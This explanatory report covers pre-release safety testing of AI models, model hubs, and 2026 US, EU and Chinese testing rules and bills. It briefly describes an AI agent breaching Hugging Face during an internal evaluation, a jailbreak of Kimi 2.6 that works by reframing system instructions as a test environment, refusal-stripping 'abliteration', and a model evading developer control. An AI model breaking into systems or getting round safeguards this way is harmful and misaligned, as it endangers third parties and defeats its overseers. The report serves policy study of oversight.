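# Government-Required Safety Testing of AI Models Before Release, and Automated Checks on Model Hubs

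## What is tested, when, and by whom

Pre-release safety testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities, and for weaknesses in its protections, before the public can use it. Developers of the largest models already test their own products and give some outside testers early access. Legislators in several countries are deciding whether to require such tests, and whether to require them when a company opens an online service, when it publishes a model's files, or when anyone uploads such files to a website that distributes them.

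### Weights and hubs

A large language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model's output fits the data. Anyone who has the weights, and computers large enough to hold them, can run the model and change it, usually by fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training on chosen examples. Developers fine-tune a raw model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as help with a chemical weapon. Anyone else who has the weights can remove those refusals with more fine-tuning.

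A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and block it, while an open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware, where the developer can't see it.

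People usually get open weights from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models from many parties. Hugging Face is among the most widely used. More than 18 million people share over 3 million models there, according to Nvidia figures cited in International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*.

### Two routes from training to the public

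A government could require a test before a model's training ends, using one of the intermediate copies that the developer saves. It could also require one when the developer fine-tunes the model and its own staff start to use it. A rule tied to public release would not cover this stage, although harm can begin there. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

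Next the company adds filters on requests and answers, sets up account monitoring, and opens the service. Most proposals for pre-release testing would place the test in the weeks just before the service opens. Some companies launch in stages, however, so the release date can be unclear. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would first give its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before wider release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anyone drafting a testing rule has to decide whether access for a few partners already counts as release. After the launch, each large update to the model is another chance to test.

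A company that trains a similar model but intends to give the weights away follows the same path up to the end of fine-tuning. Its staff then package the weights as files, write a description, and upload both to a hub. A government could require a test before the upload, or it could forbid the hub to make the files downloadable until a test result exists. Once the files are public, other people download them, and some fine-tune the model, merge it with another, or compress it to fit a smaller computer, then upload the result as a derivative model. The hub could also check each of these uploads, which the original developer may not know about, but it could not check copies that stay on private disks.

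The US government often tests foreign models only after their release. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), completed its assessment afterwards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The government can use an assessment at that stage to warn buyers and inform policy, but not to prevent the release.

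### Capability, safeguards and files

The phrase "safety test" covers at least three different procedures, and a pass on one of them tells very little about the other two.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published an example on 1 December 2026. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no planted route for an attacker. It gave each model a computer connected to the network but no login credentials, and asked it to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours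 and cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders watched the network, and a fault in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But better software around the model or a larger budget could have raised the scores, and AISI asked readers to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test is good evidence of ability on one small network, but much weaker evidence that the models would succeed against a real company with an alert security team.

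In a safeguard evaluation, testers leave a model's protections on and try to get past them. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, did this with Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. Its researcher tampered with the system instructions, the pre-written text that governs how the model responds, so that the model treated the conversation as an exercise in a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. CBS News reports that the process took a week. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings, and Moonshot did not reply to CBS News. Mindgard showed only that the model's refusals could be bypassed, and a capability evaluation would be needed to determine whether the recipes would have worked.

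A file scan does not run the model. Some file formats can carry program code alongside the weights, and that code runs when a user loads the file. Suppose someone uploads a small translation model whose file also contains a command to fetch a program from an unknown server. A scanner that lists the commands in the file would flag it within seconds, but testing the translations would not find it. A bigger problem for automating safety on a hub is that a file scan would miss a model's dangerous capabilities. A clean file containing the weights of a model that can break into Zero Energy would pass, because the weights are only numbers.

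### Why timing matters more for open weights

If a hosted model turns out to have a fault, its developer can patch the model, tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the service. Anthropic did some of this in 2026 after it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These remedies can't undo harm that users have already done, but they let the developer correct the mistake when a model has wrongly passed a safety test.

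This remedy is not available once weights are published. A hub can delete its own copy, but not the copies people have downloaded. Users also routinely remove a model's refusals with a technique called "abliteration". Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for the word on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, or about one in 375 of the roughly 3 million on the site. Safeguards tested before publication may therefore not last, so the results of capability tests run with safeguards off are a better guide to what downloaders will eventually have.

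Testers and users get more out of a model as they learn to work with it, so a test just before release may understate what the model will do a year later. Developers can retest a hosted model and act on the result, but when they retest an open-weight model, they can apply the result only to their next model.

Delaying the release of weights also harms people, so none of this settles whether governments should hold them back. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more generally in a public letter the same month that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in a blog post days later, saying he thought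 it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop.

### The bodies involved

CAISI tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. An executive order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified threshold of cyber capability.

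Britain set up AISI in 2023, and its staff often get access to models before launch. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models. Under the Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them.

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a private company, for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI. International Business Times reports that Nvidia committed, in its filing with the US securities regulator, to keep letting people upload and download the models of their choosing. A compulsory test before upload would restrict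 that freedom.

### From a reporting duty to voluntary access

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order required developers of major AI systems to share vital information with the Commerce Department, including their safety test results. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The requirement fell short of that aim because companies had to report results but did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, and they did not need government approval before release.

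The same order called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, carried it out and compared three policy options in its 2024 report. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, restricting open weights might keep models with specialised biological training from people who would misuse them. It would also hamper outside research, might drive investment and talent abroad, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but would leave the government poorly informed about the risks.

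NTIA chose the third course, monitoring, in which the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and intervene once a threshold is crossed. It based this choice on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what would exist without them. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about this risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. Its list of possible later measures included ordering hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites.

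Whether that choice is sound depends on two things NTIA identified: the government's ability to monitor, which NTIA judged inadequate in 2024, and the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it concedes that K3 trails the best closed models overall. Moonshot is describing its own product, but if its claim is even roughly right, the runway for some abilities is short.

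President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The testing body, which the Biden administration had created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, survived, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", but the body's core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under CAISI, which remains the more familiar name.

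At the start of December 2026, federal testing before release is voluntary. The June order allows developers to give the government access for up to 30 days and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models, which no one can recall after release. Several bills would go further, including one from 10 November that would require NSA review before release, but none has become law. Any that do not pass by early January will lapse with this Congress. Democrats will then hold majorities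 in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

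## Choosing the legal force of the test

A legislature that wants developers to test their models has four broad choices. It can invite developers to submit models for testing voluntarily. It can require them to disclose what they tested, but let them release the model whatever the results. It can require a test and give an official the power to stop the release. Or it can forbid every release until an official licenses it.

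A government agency can keep a dangerous model off the market with either a power to block releases or a licensing law. If the agency does nothing, the developer can release the model under a power to block, but has to keep waiting under a licensing law. An agency with too few testers would therefore let untested models out if it could only block, and would delay harmless ones if it issued licences.

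### Voluntary access: the order of June 2026

Federal policy takes the weakest of these forms, although officials first considered stronger ones. An early draft of the June order would have made the review mandatory, and a later draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. President Trump rejected a version hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, as the lobbying firm BGR recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, asks for up to 30 days of access.

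*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the procedure. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security develop classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. They also set how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, and several other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

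The order sets a maximum of thirty days, and a developer that handed over its model for two days, or not at all, would break no rule. The order does not require the developer to wait for a result or the government to reach one, and it contains no procedure for a model that shows alarming capabilities in the tests.

The 30 days also end when the company first shares the model with partners, which may be long before the public launch. Suppose a company gives the government a model on 1 March, shares it with partners on 31 March, and releases it to everyone on 1 June. The government's access under the order could end two months before the launch, and the company could keep improving the model in the meantime.

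The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was useless for hacking but gave expert help with a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model. This narrow scope fits the order's wider purpose. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes that purpose as hardening federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and working with private companies on AI security. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under separate arrangements.

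The order's disclaimer stops officials from reading its section on model releases as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not remove powers they hold under other laws, such as the power to impose export controls. The administration placed such controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them around the start of July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that believes officials have mishandled its model cannot sue them under the order.

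Voluntary review carries risks for the companies that accept it, besides the concerns critics raise about those that decline. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing early partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

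The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutional machinery. A later Congress could make the review mandatory and reuse the benchmark, the secure facilities and the staff. In an analysis by a former counsel to Vice President Vance, BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

### The August framework

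The order set out only an outline, and officials negotiated the details with the companies during the summer. Lau and colleagues report that the White House had shared a draft with the leading laboratories by 27 July, but that no draft was public at the end of the month. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details stayed confidential when the White House finished the framework in August.

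Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios spoke to three people connected with the order, and Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays their account. Besides the exemption for open models, they described a review in which the government examines each model in a secure environment and keeps both the framework and the testing process classified. They also said the company's own employees face limits on using the new model during the 30 days. The order contains no such limit, and if the account is right, the review affects work inside the company as well as the launch. But this is a third-hand description of a secret document, and details may have been lost or distorted.

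The secrecy makes it harder to judge whether voluntary testing works. Classifying the benchmark makes sense because developers could train on the test questions if they were published. That reason doesn't apply to the number of models developers submitted, how long the reviews took, or how often developers changed their plans afterwards. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell a well-run voluntary system from one that developers ignore.

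In practice the system may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that depends on federal contracts and export permissions has reasons to accept an invitation from the officials who control them. It has less protection under informal pressure than it would under a statute, which would specify which models are subject to review and when the review must end.

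The White House has taken a similar approach in other parts of its policy. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, is voluntary, yet Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Lau and colleagues cite Bloomberg reporting that in July the administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers.

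### Required disclosure in the states

Several states already require developers to explain what they do about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *United States*, a summary by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. None of these laws requires developers to show test results to an official before releasing a model.

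California's law creates an indirect duty to test. A large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a new frontier model. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company whose framework promises a biological test before every launch therefore breaks the law if it skips one. But the company decides what its framework promises, and it can weaken the framework later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

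From 2028, Illinois will also require independent auditors to check every year whether large developers have done what the law and their own documents require. This can include reviewing test records, but it is different from testing a model. The audits are also not timed to launches, so a model released in the week after one audit could be in public use for almost a year before the next. The Illinois law therefore does not require a test before release, although an auditor could later discover that a company had failed to run one it had promised.

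Disclosure burdens developers less than a review and gives the government fewer chances to make mistakes. But it relies on someone acting on the information afterwards, which is too late once a model's weights have been published. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, tried to address this by adding an emergency power to reports and annual audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

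### Required testing and the power to block

The European Union's AI Act puts the duty to test on the developer. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act's preamble says developers should do this in particular before a model first goes on the market. However, developers do not need approval and can release a model before any official has examined the results.

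That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, with outside experts if it wishes, when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when officials need to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law therefore requires the developer to test a model before release, and any government test would normally come later.

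Members of Congress have proposed requiring a government decision before a model is released. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. That same week, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Trahan has published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

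The table lists the main terms as press accounts describe them. An independent verification organization is a government-approved private body that tests or audits developers' models.

| Proposal | Tester and time of test | Time limit | Power to block | If the government is late | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, before first release and after substantial changes | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations | Developer may release | Not reported |
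| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations, before release | Not reported | No release without approval | Release waits, unless the law sets a default | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators, before internal or external deployment | Not reported | Commerce Secretary can block | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
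| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations; time of test not reported | Not reported | Government can block dangerous models | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, periodically | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Only a court can halt a model | Release goes ahead | Not reported |

The American AI Security Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would clearly require a test before release. Anthropic's draft would not, because its evaluators would examine a company and its models at intervals, regardless of release dates. The revised FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three comprehensive bills they compare and say it has no binding federal safety standards. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) says it would set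 a federal minimum for safeguards. Both could be right if the minimum consists of procedures, such as keeping a safety plan and submitting to audits, and does not specify a required level of safety.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest in a model's development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test a model before its developer's own staff could use it. Even so, their tests might have come too late to prevent the July breach of Hugging Face, because that breach began during a test.

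Two other bills cover the stages before and after a release decision. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July, would establish a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. It does not require testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and systems that companies do not offer to others, so it would probably not cover the July breach that prompted much of the interest in the bill.

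These proposals also differ on whether states may demand more. Hashim and colleagues find it remarkable that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. If federal law sets only a minimum, a developer could pass the federal review and still have to satisfy a stricter test in California. States can then respond when Congress is slow, but developers face duplicate testing.

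### When the government misses its deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, a company would have to give the NSA its model and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The first review period would last 30 days, and an extension would add another 30. MeriTalk reports that the company could deploy the model if the government did not finish the required process in time.

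This default protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also weakens the law when the agency cannot keep up with reviews. Suppose ten models arrive every 60 days and the testers can review six in that time. Four in every ten models would be released without a completed review, or about 24 of 60 in a year. If the law instead required a licence and set no default, about 24 models would be waiting for review after a year, and a developer joining the queue then would wait around 240 days for its review to begin.

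The figures are invented. An agency would not have to review models in order of arrival, and could give the most capable ones a full review while clearing minor updates in a day. With good sorting, the 24 unreviewed models would be the least worrying of the 60. Bad sorting would matter more under a release default, because a dangerous model among the 24 would reach the public, whereas under a licence it would stay in the queue with the harmless ones.

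A default also gives developers a reason to be slow. A company could use up much of the 60 days by answering questions late or supplying a version of the model that was hard to run. Drafters can remove most of that incentive by starting the 60 days only when the agency has received everything it needs. They could also vary the default by type of release, so that a missed deadline allows the release of a hosted model but not of open weights. The press accounts do not describe any bill that does this.

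### How much an official must prove

The more the government must show before it can block a release, the weaker its power to block, and under Anthropic's draft it would have to show a great deal. According to Politico, the government could stop a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster that left over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or that caused losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.

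Under this standard, the government could have worrying test results and still lose in court. If it relied on the evidence from AISI's simulated network, its lawyer would have to argue that break-ins on one small, undefended network show an imminent billion-dollar loss at real companies. A capability evaluation seldom supports such a specific claim, because it doesn't establish who will use the model, against whom, or when.

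Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. This is presumably because, although today's review is voluntary, the administration can use broad powers such as export controls, and a statute that listed the permitted grounds for a block could narrow that freedom. Hashim sees the draft as a victory for Anthropic's business interests over its stated safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill reflected sensible policies the company had been advocating since June.

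The risk of abuse is a better argument for a high bar than the company's commercial interest. An official who can block a model on a vague finding of danger can also use that power to punish a company that has fallen out with the government. Londoño's warning about a voluntary system applies even more strongly to a compulsory one. Requiring a judge's approval would guard against such abuse, although the judge would have to weigh classified and highly technical evidence quickly. Drafters could keep the judge but set a lower bar than proof of an imminent catastrophe.

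The October draft is a poor guide to what Anthropic would now accept, because the company's position has changed. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

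Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, a developer whose model failed a government safety standard would be in breach even if nobody could name a likely victim. The Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would reserve its emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words, and its sponsors promise due process for developers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The bill's effect would depend largely on the standards, which officials have yet to write.

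An older bill shows that Congress could require developers to have a model tested without requiring the model to pass. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy Department programme to test the most powerful models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to a summary of the bill by the security company ObjectSecurity, a developer could not deploy such a model without complying with the programme, which would include adversarial tests, some of them classified, and formal reports on risks such as loss of control. A company that deployed a model in breach of this rule would owe at least $1 million a day.

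The prohibition appears to depend on whether a developer takes part in the programme, and the stated purpose of the tests was to inform Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) calls for the programme to provide the data needed for federal oversight. Officials would then use the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the section on later oversight in the U.S. Senate version. This sequence avoids setting a pass mark before anyone knows what the tests can measure, but a developer that had cooperated could still release a model that did alarmingly well on a weapons test.

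### Licences, charters and China's filing system

A licence puts the burden on the developer, who has to get approval before selling a model. The MONITOR Act would create such a system for advanced models, with independent verification organizations doing the testing. Medicines are already regulated this way, and a company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. AI testing is somewhat less reliable than this comparison suggests, because a drug trial measures effects on patients with a known disease, while people testing a model have to guess at uses that nobody has thought of yet.

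Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license AI companies as well as their models. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities and obtain federal approval before releasing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework rather than an introduced bill and does not define an "AI company". The omission is serious because, under a broad definition, a two-person start-up that adapts an open-weight model could need a federal charter.

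Some members of Congress think no licensing system would be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would still need a test to decide which models are too powerful.

China's rules are the closest to a licence now in force. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include most public chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and its provincial offices review the filing before the service opens to the public, so the filing works much like an approval.

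China therefore requires a test before public launch, although the provider usually runs it or hires someone to do so. The assessment concentrates on the service's outputs, including politically prohibited content, so a pass is weak evidence that the model can't help with hacking or biological weapons. The measures also exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the public in China. On that wording, a company that only published weights would not have to carry out the assessment. The Chinese system shows that a government can make large technology companies obtain clearance for many launches, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could run demanding capability tests at the same pace.

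### Would the rules be obsolete at once?

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, opposes fixed rules because he thinks they would be obsolete as soon as the government wrote them. Recent timetables give him some support. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but call this delay its biggest problem. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, and a test designed around the models of 2026 would by then be measuring the wrong things.

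The argument is strong against writing a particular test, score or computing threshold into a statute, but much weaker against a statute that requires developers to submit their models and lets an agency update the tests. The June order already directs officials to "develop and maintain" a benchmark, and keeping a benchmark current does not depend on the developer's consent. The American AI Security Act would leave the details to Commerce Department regulations, and the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on matters such as how fast a developer's capabilities may grow. These rules could go out of date, but an agency can revise them without waiting for Congress.

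Delegation also gives officials discretion over each detail that Congress leaves out, so the companies most worried about political favouritism have reason to want those details in the statute. A workable law would probably set the deadline, the grounds for a block and the right of appeal, and leave the tests to people who can change them every few months. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would cover part of the gap before the rest of the act took effect, but only for dangers that someone had already noticed.

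Voluntary arrangements can also be short-lived. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty less than 15 months after Biden imposed it, and any later president could revoke the June order as easily. A statute would make it easier to plan, both for a company deciding whether to build secure facilities for government testers and for an agency deciding whether to hire those testers.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, because outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good reason for the government to do some of the testing, since officials with clearances know which attack methods hostile states are using and can build tests around them. It does not settle whether the review should be compulsory, because the June order lets developers invite in NSA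 staff, who have the same clearances in a voluntary review.

The better argument for compulsory testing is that voluntary testing will tend to miss some of the models that most need it. A developer that expects a good result loses little by submitting its model, while one that is short of money, behind its rivals or unsure of its safeguards has the most to gain from skipping the review. The government does not publish who takes part, so the number of models missed is unknown. A compulsory rule would change little in the short run if every leading closed developer already submits every major model on time, but if even one does not, the voluntary system fails in the case that matters most.

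Both men's arguments depend on staffing, but neither addresses it. Cairncross's preferred system needs testers who can keep the benchmark ahead of the models. Gottheimer's bill needs enough testers to finish each review within 60 days, because after that a model can be released by default, which would make the compulsory review optional again. Gottheimer has urged Congress to fund CISA, the federal agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, but the NSA would be the bottleneck under his bill.

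The makeup of Congress favours proposals with support from both parties. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which at full attendance would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined her revised bill.

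## Deciding which models must be tested

A testing law has to define which models it covers. Hugging Face alone hosts about 3 million models, many of them small or only slightly different from another. If legislators set the threshold too low, testers will spend their time on low-risk models such as translation tools, but a threshold that is too high or based on the wrong measure could let a dangerous model reach the public untested.

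Legislators and advocates have proposed thresholds based on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured capability, and its number of users. A developer knows its finances and how much computing power it used before any test begins, but it can measure capability only by testing the model and can count users only after release.

### Training compute

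Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. A common estimate for a language model is six times the number of weights active at each step times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act gives one method for estimating compute from a model's architecture and another for estimating it from the hardware.

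The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, which means its developer must test it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can then argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings duties such as documentation but not testing.

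The American states chose a threshold ten times the EU's. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws also apply to foreign developers whose models are available in those states.

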